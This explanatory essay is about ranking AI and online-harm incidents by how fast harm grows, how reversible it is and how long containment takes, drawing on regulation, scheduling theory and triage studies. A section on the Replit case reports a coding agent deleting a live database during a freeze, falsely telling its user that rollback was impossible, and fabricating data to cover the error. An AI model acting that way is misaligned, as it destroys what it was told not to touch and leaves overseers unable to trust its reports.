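An EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders it. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without the person's consent as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report a missed deadline to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Germany used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal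 content within 24 hours. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced that limit with a duty to act "expeditiously", although Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the EU rule.

Schneider and Rizoiu also cite half-lives for several platforms from a 2023 survey. The formula gives the share of exposure that removal would still prevent after each delay:

| Platform | Half-life | After 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
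|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 18% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | Over 99% | 92% | 85% |

The Twitter half-life is much shorter than the one Pfeffer and colleagues measured, and the slow tails mean the real shares on Twitter and Facebook are higher. Even so, 48 hours is late for a post on a fast feed and reasonably early for a video that people find through search, so a single limit can't suit every platform.

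These limits also start only when someone sends an order or a request. If an authority takes five hours to find a Facebook post and order its removal, only 14% of the post's exposure is still to come when the one-hour limit begins. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours once someone notifies them. Much of the delay of weeks or months therefore seems to come before anyone has flagged the post, and a stricter deadline would not shorten that part.

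The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of an image, but a cropped or re-recorded version is not identical. The victim may have to find that version, send another request and wait up to another 48 hours.

Shorter deadlines may also lead platforms to delete lawful posts for fear of a fine. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour limit over concerns about free expression. Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms remove posts immediately only in obvious cases, and reduce the visibility of other posts while reviewing them.

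### From containment to remedy

Suppose the baker's photo has been up for twelve hours, and a second fake, a notice that a gas leak has closed a school, has been up for half an hour. If left up, the photo would get 100,000 views in all and the notice 10,000, both with a two-hour half-life. The photo has about 1,600 views still to come and the notice about 8,400, so the team should remove the notice first, even though the photo has done far more harm.

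The platform can still help the baker in other ways. It can show a correction to the accounts that saw the photo, save the evidence before deleting it, and tell her what happened so that she can warn customers and claim for lost business. For intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires courts to order restitution from a person convicted of publishing them. None of this has to happen within the hour, although a correction is probably more useful while people still remember the photo. The team should move the case to whoever handles remedies instead of closing it.

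This applies to a fading post, but not necessarily to the AI system that made it. If an image generator keeps producing abusive pictures, as Grok did in early 2026, stopping it remains urgent because the total harm continues even if each picture fades.

Moderators may object that late removal still spares the victim and deters people from posting such things again. There is some evidence for deterrence. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that deleting Facebook comments led to a lasting drop in rule-breaking by first-time offenders. Other users in the same threads also broke fewer rules. But an automated system made those deletions, and deleting a comment a week late may not deter people as well. Truong and colleagues suggest that people may post less illegal content when moderation is faster, which would make deterrence another reason to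 act early.

The argument about victims is harder to test, because these studies counted posts, views and engagement and did not survey the people pictured. Views are a poor measure of harm to one person. An intimate image may already have had 99% of the views it will ever get, but the next viewer could be the victim's employer, and knowing that the image is still online may be distressing. For such images, a team should give the remaining views extra weight. It should also delete old posts even when few views remain, but one moderator can usually do that in minutes while the rest of the team works on harm that is still growing.

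## Judging whether the damage can be undone

Deleting the fake photo of the baker's arrest stops new people from seeing it, but thousands have already seen it. Some of them will read a correction, and others will keep avoiding her bakery. To rank her case against others, a responder needs to estimate how much of the damage can still be repaired. Labeling the damage "reversible" or "irreversible" is too coarse, because most harms are partly both, and how much can be repaired depends on who tries and when.

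### Four questions

It is more useful to ask what share of the loss someone can restore, what that will cost, how soon it will happen and who has to do it. Typical answers differ a great deal between kinds of harm:

| Harm | What share? | At what cost? | How soon? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a recent backup | Nearly all, except entries made since the backup | Some engineering time | Hours | The operator or its hosting company |
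| An agent deletes a database that has no backup | Whatever people can piece together from emails, receipts and logs | Weeks of staff time | Weeks or months | Staff, customers and suppliers |
| A chatbot leaks personal data | None of the secrecy, though a bank can replace a card number | Low for a card; no price buys back a diagnosis | Days for a card | Banks, and the people exposed |
| An agent pays the wrong account | Often all or nothing, depending on whether the money is still there | Fees, staff time, perhaps a lawsuit | Days to months | The receiving bank or the recipient |
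| Someone publishes a model's weights | Almost none once strangers have copies | Takedown requests are cheap but miss private copies | Never, for private copies | Hosting sites and every downloader |
| A robot injures a worker | Most of a broken wrist, none of a lost eye | Treatment, lost wages and pain | Weeks to years | Doctors and the worker |
| A chatbot spreads a false belief about a medicine | Part of it | A message to each affected user | The message goes out the same day, but the belief may linger | The operator, if it kept logs |

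The answer to the first question overstates the recoverable share when the repair is slow or expensive, because such a repair leaves some of the harm in place. Suppose an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, which would cost the clinic $100,000 if nobody restored anything. A backup brings back 90% of that value. The restoration takes a day and costs $10,000 in overtime, and the clinic loses another $15,000 because it has to close. The clinic is still $35,000 worse off, so the recoverable share is 0.65 rather than 0.9. If the restoration took five days, with the same total overtime and the same daily loss from closure, the share would fall to 0.05.

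The last question matters most when the repair depends on someone outside the organisation. A developer can ask a website to take down stolen weights, but only the people who downloaded them can delete their copies, and the developer probably doesn't know who those people are.

An operator can correct a false belief more easily than a newspaper could, because its logs may show exactly which users received the wrong answer. But the operator can't reach the people those users have told, and even people who accept a correction often continue to reason from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A false belief can also lead to worse harm. A user who was wrongly told that a heart medicine is dangerous may stop taking it tonight, so a correction is much more useful today than next week.

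It is reasonable to count compensation as repair only when the victim lost money or something money can replace, as when a refund repairs an overcharge. If any payment counted as repair, nearly every harm would be recoverable as long as someone could afford it, since a court can put a price even on a lost eye. A settlement for the eye is still worth paying, but the loss belongs in the unrecoverable part of the harm.

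### The objection that every loss is irreversible

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon on hold with a billing department, for example, will never get that afternoon back. If "irreversible" includes losses like this, it applies to every incident and can't help anyone rank them.

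Sunstein distinguishes two narrower senses of irreversibility. In the first, a step is irreversible if it removes a choice that people might want once they know more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value", and it matters mainly for deciding whether to act now or wait for information. In the second, a loss is irreversible because nothing that could be offered in exchange is the same kind of thing. Sunstein thinks the first sense fits climate change better, and the second fits the extinction of a species.

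Both senses apply to AI incidents. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the choice to restrict them later, even if no one has misused them yet. A leaked diagnosis is closer to the second sense, because the patient has lost privacy that money doesn't replace.

The four questions partly answer the objection, because the answer to each is a share, which doesn't require a sharp line between reversible and irreversible. But if each of the insurer's 40,000 overcharged customers spends ten minutes on the phone, together they lose about 6,700 hours that a refund can't return. A team that ignores this because the money is recoverable has left out a real harm. Still, it should count only the hours that a delay would add, because many of those customers would have called however quickly the refund came.

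Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions can be irreversible too, because the money or effort spent on them may never be recovered. If the insurer takes its chatbot offline for a day, a customer who needs to know that evening whether a treatment is covered will not get an answer in time. The team therefore cannot decide based only on the leak being irreversible, and has to compare the permanent losses each choice would cause.

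### The European Commission's test

The EU's AI Act needs a workable line between reversible and irreversible damage, because one of its legal duties depends on the distinction. The Act counts four kinds of harm as a serious incident, and only one of them has to be irreversible: a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The other three are death or serious harm to health, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

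The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it put out for consultation in September 2025, explains how to judge it. Providers of high-risk AI systems should consider whether the disruption

- requires someone to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contaminates water, soil or air
- loses or corrupts essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct
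- permanently disables a critical point such as a rail junction or power substation, where repair or replacement would take years
- destroys a satellite that would typically take years to replace

For most of these items, the draft uses "irreversible" to mean that repair would be very slow or would require major reconstruction, not that it would be impossible. People can rebuild a substation, for example. Only the item on records depends mainly on how much people can restore.

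That threshold is sensible for a law but a poor guide to urgency. A three-day blackout ends when the power returns, so it would probably count as reversible even if it put some small firms out of business for good. The item on contamination, by contrast, sets no minimum, so a spill that a water company can flush out in a day appears on the same list as a ruined aquifer. Since the draft offers these as aspects to take into account, a regulator could still tell the two apart.

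Outside infrastructure, the draft treats reversibility as one factor among several. For property, the factors include whether it can be restored to its former state, the economic impact, the cultural significance and the effect on livelihoods. For the environment, they include the reversibility, extent and duration of the damage. An injury can be serious even if the impairment is temporary. If a provider can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible when the two-day reporting deadline arrives, it should still file an initial report.

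The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the test stands as drafted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, described the final guidance as unpublished. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also lists the guidance as a draft. According to Latvijas Banka, the reporting duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. No provider has yet had to apply the test under the Act, and its wording could change before one does.

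### Scales that already grade reversibility

Other fields have long graded harm partly by reversibility. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts product recalls into three classes. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing serious health consequences or death. A Class II product may cause temporary or medically reversible consequences, or has only a remote probability of causing serious ones. A Class III product is unlikely to harm anyone's health. Class II therefore covers both a rash that will clear up and a very small chance of death, and a responder who knows only the class can't tell which it is.

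MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US military's standard for system safety, grades the worst that a hazard could do:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
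| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Any one column is enough to put a hazard in a category. The columns for people and the environment account for permanence, but the money column is based only on the amount. If the insurer used this scale, its $2 million billing error would be Critical, the same category as a permanent disability, even though the insurer can refund the charges. The leaked diagnoses would not fit in any column. Engineers use the standard to find hazards while designing equipment, before there is any harm to undo. These gaps matter less for that purpose, but they are a reason not to copy the scale into an incident plan.

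The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since superseded, came closer to what a responder needs by defining four levels of recoverability. "Regular" means the team can predict the recovery time and has the resources it needs. "Supplemented" means the time is predictable but the team needs more resources. "Extended" means the time is unpredictable and the team needs outside help. "Not Recoverable" means recovery is impossible.

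These levels cover cost, speed and, to some extent, who does the work. A team can often choose one within minutes because it usually knows whether it has handled something similar before. But the levels measure the responders' effort rather than the victims' loss, so an attack that permanently destroys half a firm's files but leaves the rest restorable within hours has no obvious place on the scale.

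NIST dropped the scale, along with other guidance at that level of detail, when it replaced the guide in 2025. It explained that response methods change too often and differ too much between organisations for one static document to cover.

### Harm already done and harm still to come

As with the insurer's leak, unrecoverable harm is urgent while a team can still prevent it and much less urgent afterwards. It still needs some attention at that point, and NIST told handlers in its 2012 guide to investigate "Not Recoverable" incidents.

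Harm that has already happened can also be urgent, if the chance to repair it is running out.

| | Nobody can repair it | Someone can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| **Still to come** | Contain it first | Contain it when there is time, unless repair will get harder |
| **Already done** | Help the victims and investigate, without displacing urgent containment | Repair it quickly if the chance is running out |

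Suppose a purchasing agent sent $50,000 to a fraudster yesterday. The company's bank estimates a 60% chance that the receiving bank can freeze the money if it asks this morning, but only 20% if it waits until tonight. Waiting would cut the expected recovery from $30,000 to $10,000, so a phone call of a few minutes this morning would prevent $20,000 in expected harm, even though the payment has already gone.

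Suppose a database is deleted and its backups expire after seven days. For the first six days, the team can put more urgent work ahead of the restoration if the business can manage without the data. On the seventh, the team has to restore the database before the backups expire. A responder should therefore record both whether recovery is possible and when each chance of recovery ends.

### How often AI agents do things nobody can undo

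Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an early estimate of how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an AI agent, such as running a command or sending a message. About 0.8% of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified the actions, and privacy limits prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The sample also mixes real work with tests, and nearly half of it comes from software engineering. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so the share of irreversible actions may well be higher for agents that handle payments or customers' complaints.

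Looking at calls one at a time also misses the effect of combining them. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and deleting that backup is reversible while the file is intact, but an agent that does both has destroyed the data.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^100). They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending out emails, so the chance is likely lower for most tasks. The 0.8% also describes all actions, most of which harm nobody, while an incident team sees only the ones that went wrong, so it doesn't mean that 99% of incidents are reversible.

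### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent wrongly reported that its own mistake could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze in which it was not supposed to change anything. Its messages to Lemkin then stated that a rollback would not work, but the rollback did work. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

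If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that one command could have restored. In a company with several open incidents, the false answer could also have distorted how it ranked them. A team that thinks a loss is complete and permanent has no reason to hurry, and may let the backup expire.

Accounts of the case disagree about the outcome. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported that Replit had confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* said Lemkin could not roll back, but also reported that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated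 entry in its incident monitor, still records "permanent data loss". Anyone who uses past incidents to estimate how much damage can be undone should check how each one ended, because the first reports may never have been corrected.

An agent's account is weak evidence about backups, since the model may have no access to them and can still give a confident answer. Responders should first cut off the agent's write access so that it can't damage any remaining copies. They can then check the list of backups themselves, restore one into a separate database and compare the number of records with what they expect. A table that looks full is not enough, because the data in it may be fabricated. According to the OECD's entry, the Replit agent had fabricated data to cover up its error.

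Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation should prevent some deletions, and better rollback means more of those that still happen can be undone.

### Saving the earlier state before an agent acts

Operators can also prepare in advance to make more of an agent's mistakes reversible. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent can only suggest actions. A separate program checks each suggestion and carries out the ones it approves. Before any destructive action, a component called Chronicle saves a copy of whatever the action will change.

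Suppose the agent tries to overwrite a shop's price list. Chronicle first copies the old list and records which action triggered the copy and when, then lets the overwrite go ahead. If a clerk later notices that every price is wrong, the shop can restore the old list with one command. Because the agent can't alter the saved copies, a wrong answer from it about rollback, like the one Lemkin received, would matter much less.

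Fokou built a working version, OpenParallax, which blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks in its default configuration. The evaluation measured blocking, false alarms and speed, but not how reliably Chronicle restores what a missed attack destroys, which an incident responder would most want to know.

The design has limits even on the operator's own machines. Chronicle saves a copy only if the system recognises the action as destructive. Fokou's general principle includes database writes, but the description of the working version mentions only file overwrites, file deletions and configuration changes, so it might not have covered a deletion like Replit's. By default, Chronicle keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. If new copies replace the oldest, an agent that changes ten files a minute would push out the first copy in about ten minutes, long before the clerk notices on Friday.

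Restoring a mailbox from a saved copy can remove the sender's record of an email to a customer, but not the customer's copy. Similarly, a payment changes an account at another bank, and restoring the payer's records wouldn't reverse that change. A leak leaves the original file intact, so there is nothing to restore. Fokou acknowledges that saved copies can't guarantee that effects on outside systems can be reversed, and recommends human approval before any irreversible external action.

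Anthropic warns that making people approve every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would be far less work. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, a person would check about one action in 125, provided the system could identify the irreversible ones. An operator could also hold non-urgent messages for ten minutes before sending them, which gives a monitor or staff member time to cancel them.

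## Putting several incidents in order

To put several incidents in order, a team needs to estimate how long each will take to contain, as well as how fast it does harm and how much of that harm can be repaired. An incident that takes ten minutes to contain may deserve to go first even when a worse one is waiting, because the worse one then waits only ten minutes longer.

### A rule for one team

The rule has two steps:

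cost of delay = gross harm per hour × (1 − recoverable share)

priority score = cost of delay ÷ hours needed to contain the incident

The team contains the incident with the highest score first, then the next highest. The rule assumes that one team works on one incident at a time and that each incident does harm at a steady rate until the team contains it.

Suppose the insurer has two new incidents:

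| Incident | Gross harm per hour | Recoverable share | Cost of delay per hour | Hours to contain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a billing agent overcharges customers | $20,000 | 0.95 | $1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| B: a claims agent pays fraudsters | $3,000 | 0 | $3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

B goes first. It runs for three hours and costs $9,000, while A runs for five hours and costs $5,000, for a total of $14,000 in unrecoverable harm. If A went first, it would cost $2,000 and B would cost $15,000, for a total of $17,000. A team that sorted by gross harm would start with A and lose an extra $3,000.

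The result depends heavily on the estimate that refunds and apologies would repair 95% of the harm from A. At 90%, A's cost of delay would double to $2,000 an hour and the two scores would be equal. At 80%, A should go first. When most of a harm is recoverable, the team should therefore concentrate on estimating the part that isn't.

### Why the rule works

Wayne E. Smith published this rule in 1956 for jobs waiting at a single machine. The proof compares two neighbours in the queue.

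Swapping two adjacent incidents in any sequence doesn't affect the others, because the pair still takes the same total time. If A is just ahead of B, swapping them lets the team contain B two hours sooner, which saves 2 × $3,000 = $6,000. The team contains A three hours later, which adds 3 × $1,000 = $3,000. The swap therefore saves a net $3,000, the difference between the two totals above.

In general, incident X should stay ahead of its neighbour Y if

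X's cost of delay × Y's hours > Y's cost of delay × X's hours

Dividing each side by both numbers of hours turns this into a comparison of scores, so X should stay ahead if its score is higher. Any queue that isn't sorted by score has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total. The team can repeat such swaps until the queue is sorted. Since every swap lowers the total, no other order has a lower total than the sorted one.

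If the hours are uncertain, the team can use the average it expects for each incident, because the expected effect of a swap depends only on those averages.

### Where the rule fails

**Deadlines.** Suppose the team also discovers incident C, an unrecoverable $30,000 payment that an agent has scheduled for hour 5. Stopping it takes one hour, so the team must start by hour 4. The rule has no sensible score for C. Waiting costs nothing at first, which gives C a score of zero and puts it last. Spreading the $30,000 over five hours gives it a score of 6,000 and puts it first. Neither position is the best one:

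| Order | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | $6,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| C, B, A | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| A, C, B | $2,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| C, A, B | $3,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| B, A, C | $5,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 | $44,000 |
| A, B, C | $2,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $47,000 |

To find the best order here, the team sorts the steady incidents by score and then puts C in the latest gap that still meets its deadline. B ends at hour 3 and A would end at hour 5, so C goes between them.

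That leaves only one hour to spare. If the team can't pause B halfway, starting with C costs $3,000 when B finishes on time and saves $26,000 when B overruns by more than an hour. Starting with C is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an overrun is above about 10%.

**Harm that changes speed.** The swap argument works only if an hour's delay adds the same amount of harm whenever it happens. That isn't true of a harm that multiplies or a post that is losing its audience. In these cases, the team can forecast the total harm for every possible order and choose the order with the lowest total. For a harm that multiplies, the team needs a growth estimate. Three incidents have six possible orders and five have 120, which a spreadsheet can compare in seconds.

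With several teams, handling the highest scores first is still a reasonable starting point, but a long job with a high cost of delay may need to start early. Suppose two teams share three incidents. P and Q each cost $1,100 an hour and take one hour to contain, while R costs $2,000 an hour and takes two. P and Q have the higher scores, so the teams start with them and R waits until hour 1, for a total of $8,200. If one team had started with R while the other handled P and then Q, the total would have been $7,300. If the teams can work together on one incident and halve the time it takes, they count as a single team and the original rule applies.

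If incidents A and B both depend on the same account, and disabling that account takes three hours, the team should treat them as one job with a cost of delay of $4,000 an hour. Containing them together costs $12,000, which is less than containing them separately in either order.

### Scoring systems and decision trees

Some published methods add up ratings to produce a score, and others use a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that ends in a category. Most don't calculate how much harm a delay would cause.

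The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) to judge which incidents matter most to the country. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list the system's eight factors: functional impact, information impact, recoverability, the location of the activity, the type of activity, who the attacker is, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and potential impact. Recoverability covers reversibility, but no factor covers speed of harm. CISA combines its ratings of the factors into a weighted average from 0 to 100, which determines the priority level, according to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*. Outsiders can't tell how much recoverability affects the score, because the weights in the public version, NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, are only illustrative.

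Averaging also treats recoverability differently from the rule. Suppose a simplified score gives 70% of the weight to an incident's size and 30% to how unrecoverable its harm is, each rated from 0 to 100. A gets 100 for size and 5 for unrecoverability, and B gets 15 and 100. A's average is 71.5 and B's is 40.5, so A goes first even though B does three times as much unrecoverable harm per hour. Multiplying the two ratings (100 × 5% and 15 × 100%) gives 5 for A and 15 for B, which matches the unrecoverable harm each does per hour.

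CISA uses a decision tree for a related problem, which software flaws to fix first. The tree, a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), sorts flaws into four categories: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA (2022) asks whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much control it gives them, how important the affected systems are and how badly people could suffer. It also asks whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in, which CISA describes as a measure of the ease and speed of exploitation.

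In a decision tree, speed can count for more in some situations than in others. If attackers are actively using a flaw that gives them partial control of an important system, being able to automate the attack raises the category from Attend to Act. If the same flaw is in an unimportant system and nobody is using it, automation doesn't change the category.

The tree accounts for reversibility less than its labels suggest. The highest level of harm to the public is called "Irreversible", but its examples mostly describe very large harms, such as multiple deaths or the collapse of an election system. An injury to a user appears one level lower, whether it is a sprain or a lost hand. The tree also doesn't account for how long a fix will take. CISA recommends recording how difficult the fix is, but this doesn't change the priority.

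In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to use a shorter decision tree, partly because AI may reduce the time between a fix's release and the first attacks on systems without it (CISA, 2026). CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the tree's four questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers already use, whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control of the system. The answers lead to a deadline of 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled upgrade.

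Changing the automation answer from no to yes shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible combinations of answers to the other three questions. Changing the answer on total control, which is closer to severity, shortens it in only four. Speed therefore affects the deadline more often than the amount of control does, and reversibility doesn't affect it at all.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, has tied its own rules to the same date. The tree still has gaps, because CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no fix or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. New AI failures will often lack a fix too, or do harm before anyone has listed them.

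An AI incident team could adapt the automation question by asking whether further harm requires someone to act. A chatbot gives dangerous instructions only when someone asks for them, whereas an agent that pays invoices can keep paying them all night. But a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a harm that doubles every ten minutes from one that doubles every day.

Guidance written specifically for AI incidents gives responders less help with ranking. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends triage by severity, "blast radius" (how much the incident affects), regulatory exposure and the impact on patients or customers. It then tells responders to assign priority based on impact. Neither speed nor reversibility is among these criteria. The framework leaves the criteria for severity to each playbook, a prepared plan for one type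 of incident. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data has a fixed priority of 2 and a fixed severity of 75, so an incident would get the same ranking whether the model was still in testing or already answering a million users.

The response system proposed by Japan's AI Safety Institute, AI-IRS, has no severity levels and doesn't rank incidents. The institute also proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer an incident's cause and choose the smallest set of components to stop. That could shorten containment, which would raise the incident's score under the rule, but the judge wouldn't decide which of two incidents to handle first.

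| Method | What it ranks | Uses speed? | Uses reversibility? | Uses containment time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's incident score | Cyber incidents | No | Yes, as one factor of eight | No |
| SSVC tree, 2022 | Software flaws | Yes, through automation | Mostly in name | No |
| SSVC tree, 2026 | Software flaws | Yes, through automation | No | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI | AI security incidents | No | No | No |
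| AI-IRS | Nothing | No | No | No, though it aims to shorten it |

More official guidance may follow. NIST's May 2026 *AI Incident Response* workshop slides describe plans for recommendations on responding to AI misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

A decision tree is quick and needs no arithmetic, but it leaves incidents in the same category tied. A team can combine it with a score, using a few questions to sort incidents into broad groups and then the score to rank the incidents within each group.

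### Deaths and dollars

The rule works in the insurer's example because every harm is measured in dollars. If a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous drug dose while its billing agent overcharges patients, responders can't use the rule to compare the two incidents until someone assigns a dollar value to a death.

Most teams can avoid making that calculation during an incident by sorting incidents into tiers first:

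1. Incidents that could kill or permanently injure someone
2. Other serious harm to people that money can't repair, such as a leaked diagnosis
3. Financial losses and disruption

The team handles the tiers in order, starting with the first. Within a tier, it can apply the rule in whatever unit fits, such as people exposed per hour. Emergency departments similarly separate patients who need immediate life-saving treatment from everyone else.

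Followed strictly, this order would put a one-in-a-billion chance of death ahead of a loss of $10 million an hour, which is absurd. The first tier therefore needs a minimum, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of a death in the next hour. But any minimum also implies a dollar value for preventing a death. Putting an incident at this minimum ahead of B, which loses $3,000 an hour, implies that preventing a death is worth more than $30 million if both take equally long to contain. Managers should work out that figure in advance and check that they can defend it.

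The tiers also don't reflect how long an incident takes to contain. If a first-tier incident will take twenty hours, it makes little sense to leave a third-tier incident running all day when one engineer could stop it in five minutes. The team can handle very short jobs out of order, preferably while the engineers on the larger incident are waiting for a test or a restart.

### Slow harms that never reach the front

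Suppose an AI model that screens job applications wrongly rejects a few good candidates each day. The team estimates the harm at $200 an hour, none of it recoverable, and expects containment to take ten hours. This incident, D, has a score of 20. If incidents with higher scores keep arriving, the team may never get to D, although it does $33,600 of harm a week, more than twice the total from A, B and C in their best order.

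One remedy is to raise an incident's score while it waits. If D's score doubles every week, it passes A's score of 500 during the fifth week, after about $156,000 of harm. If it doubles every two days, it passes A's score after about nine days and $45,000 of harm.

Raising scores over time can be expensive when the scores are accurate. Putting D ahead of A delays A by ten hours, which costs $10,000, and brings D forward by two hours, which saves $400. Raising scores makes more sense as a safeguard against bad estimates. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, few may realise that an AI system caused it, so the team may receive few reports and set the cost of delay too low. The team should therefore re-estimate the cost of delay for an incident that has waited a long time before raising its score.

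Reserving some staff for slow incidents is often cheaper. If one of five engineers works only on slow incidents, and the other work divides evenly among the other four, containing A and B takes 25% longer and costs $3,500 more. Working alone, the reserved engineer would need about 50 hours to contain D, which would otherwise keep causing $33,600 of harm a week for as long as urgent work kept arriving.

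Hospitals already reserve capacity in this way. According to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, they often send patients with minor problems to a separate stream for rapid treatment. The long waits are in the middle of the five triage levels, which holds 50% to 70% of patients, including many whose condition could improve or worsen. An incident team should watch its own middle tier for the same reason.

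If the customers overcharged in incident A can't get full refunds after the accounts close on Friday, A also has a deadline, and the team should schedule it the same way as C.

### When people score the same incident differently

A ranking rule can put incidents in the wrong order if people rate them incorrectly, and evidence from medicine suggests that quick ratings are often wrong. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax et al., 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Staff had given each patient one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, the most widely used triage system in the US. The researchers then used the medical records to determine which level would have been right.

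Staff chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated 28.9% of patients as too urgent and 3.3% as not urgent enough. Critically ill patients are a small minority of all visits, so mistakes in rating them have little effect on the 3.3%. Of the patients who turned out to need a life-stabilising intervention, staff had put only 65.9% in the two most urgent levels. An incident team that checks its ranking should likewise look separately at its worst incidents, because a good overall error rate can hide poor results for them.

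A later study of more than a million children's visits in the same health system found that staff were even less accurate. They rated 34.1% of visits correctly, overestimated the urgency of 58.5% and underestimated the urgency of 7.4%, MDedge reported.

Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, since the medical records contain facts that nobody knew when the patient arrived. That doesn't easily explain the differences between groups. After adjusting for other factors, Sax and colleagues found that staff were 18.5% more likely to underrate the urgency of Black patients than of White patients, and 41% more likely to do so for Black men than for White women. In Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Sax said that a subjective triage method was probably part of the cause and that a more objective one could help.

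Security specialists also disagree when they rate software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and different people are supposed to reach comparable scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several parts of the score inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated in the main survey, so even one expert working alone may not be consistent.

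CVSS scores and triage levels aren't costs of delay, so these error rates don't carry over directly to the ranking rule. The rule does have some protection against small errors. Putting two neighbouring incidents in the wrong order costs

X's hours × Y's hours × the difference between their scores

For A and B, this is 2 × 3 × 500 = $3,000. If their scores had been 950 and 1,000, a team could easily have put them in the wrong order, but the mistake would have cost only $300. Teams are most likely to misorder incidents with similar scores, and those mistakes cost the least per hour of work involved.

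Large errors still cause harm, and so do errors that are always in the same direction. If a team consistently underestimates harm to people who rarely complain, those people will wait longer every time, and averaging over many incidents won't correct the bias.

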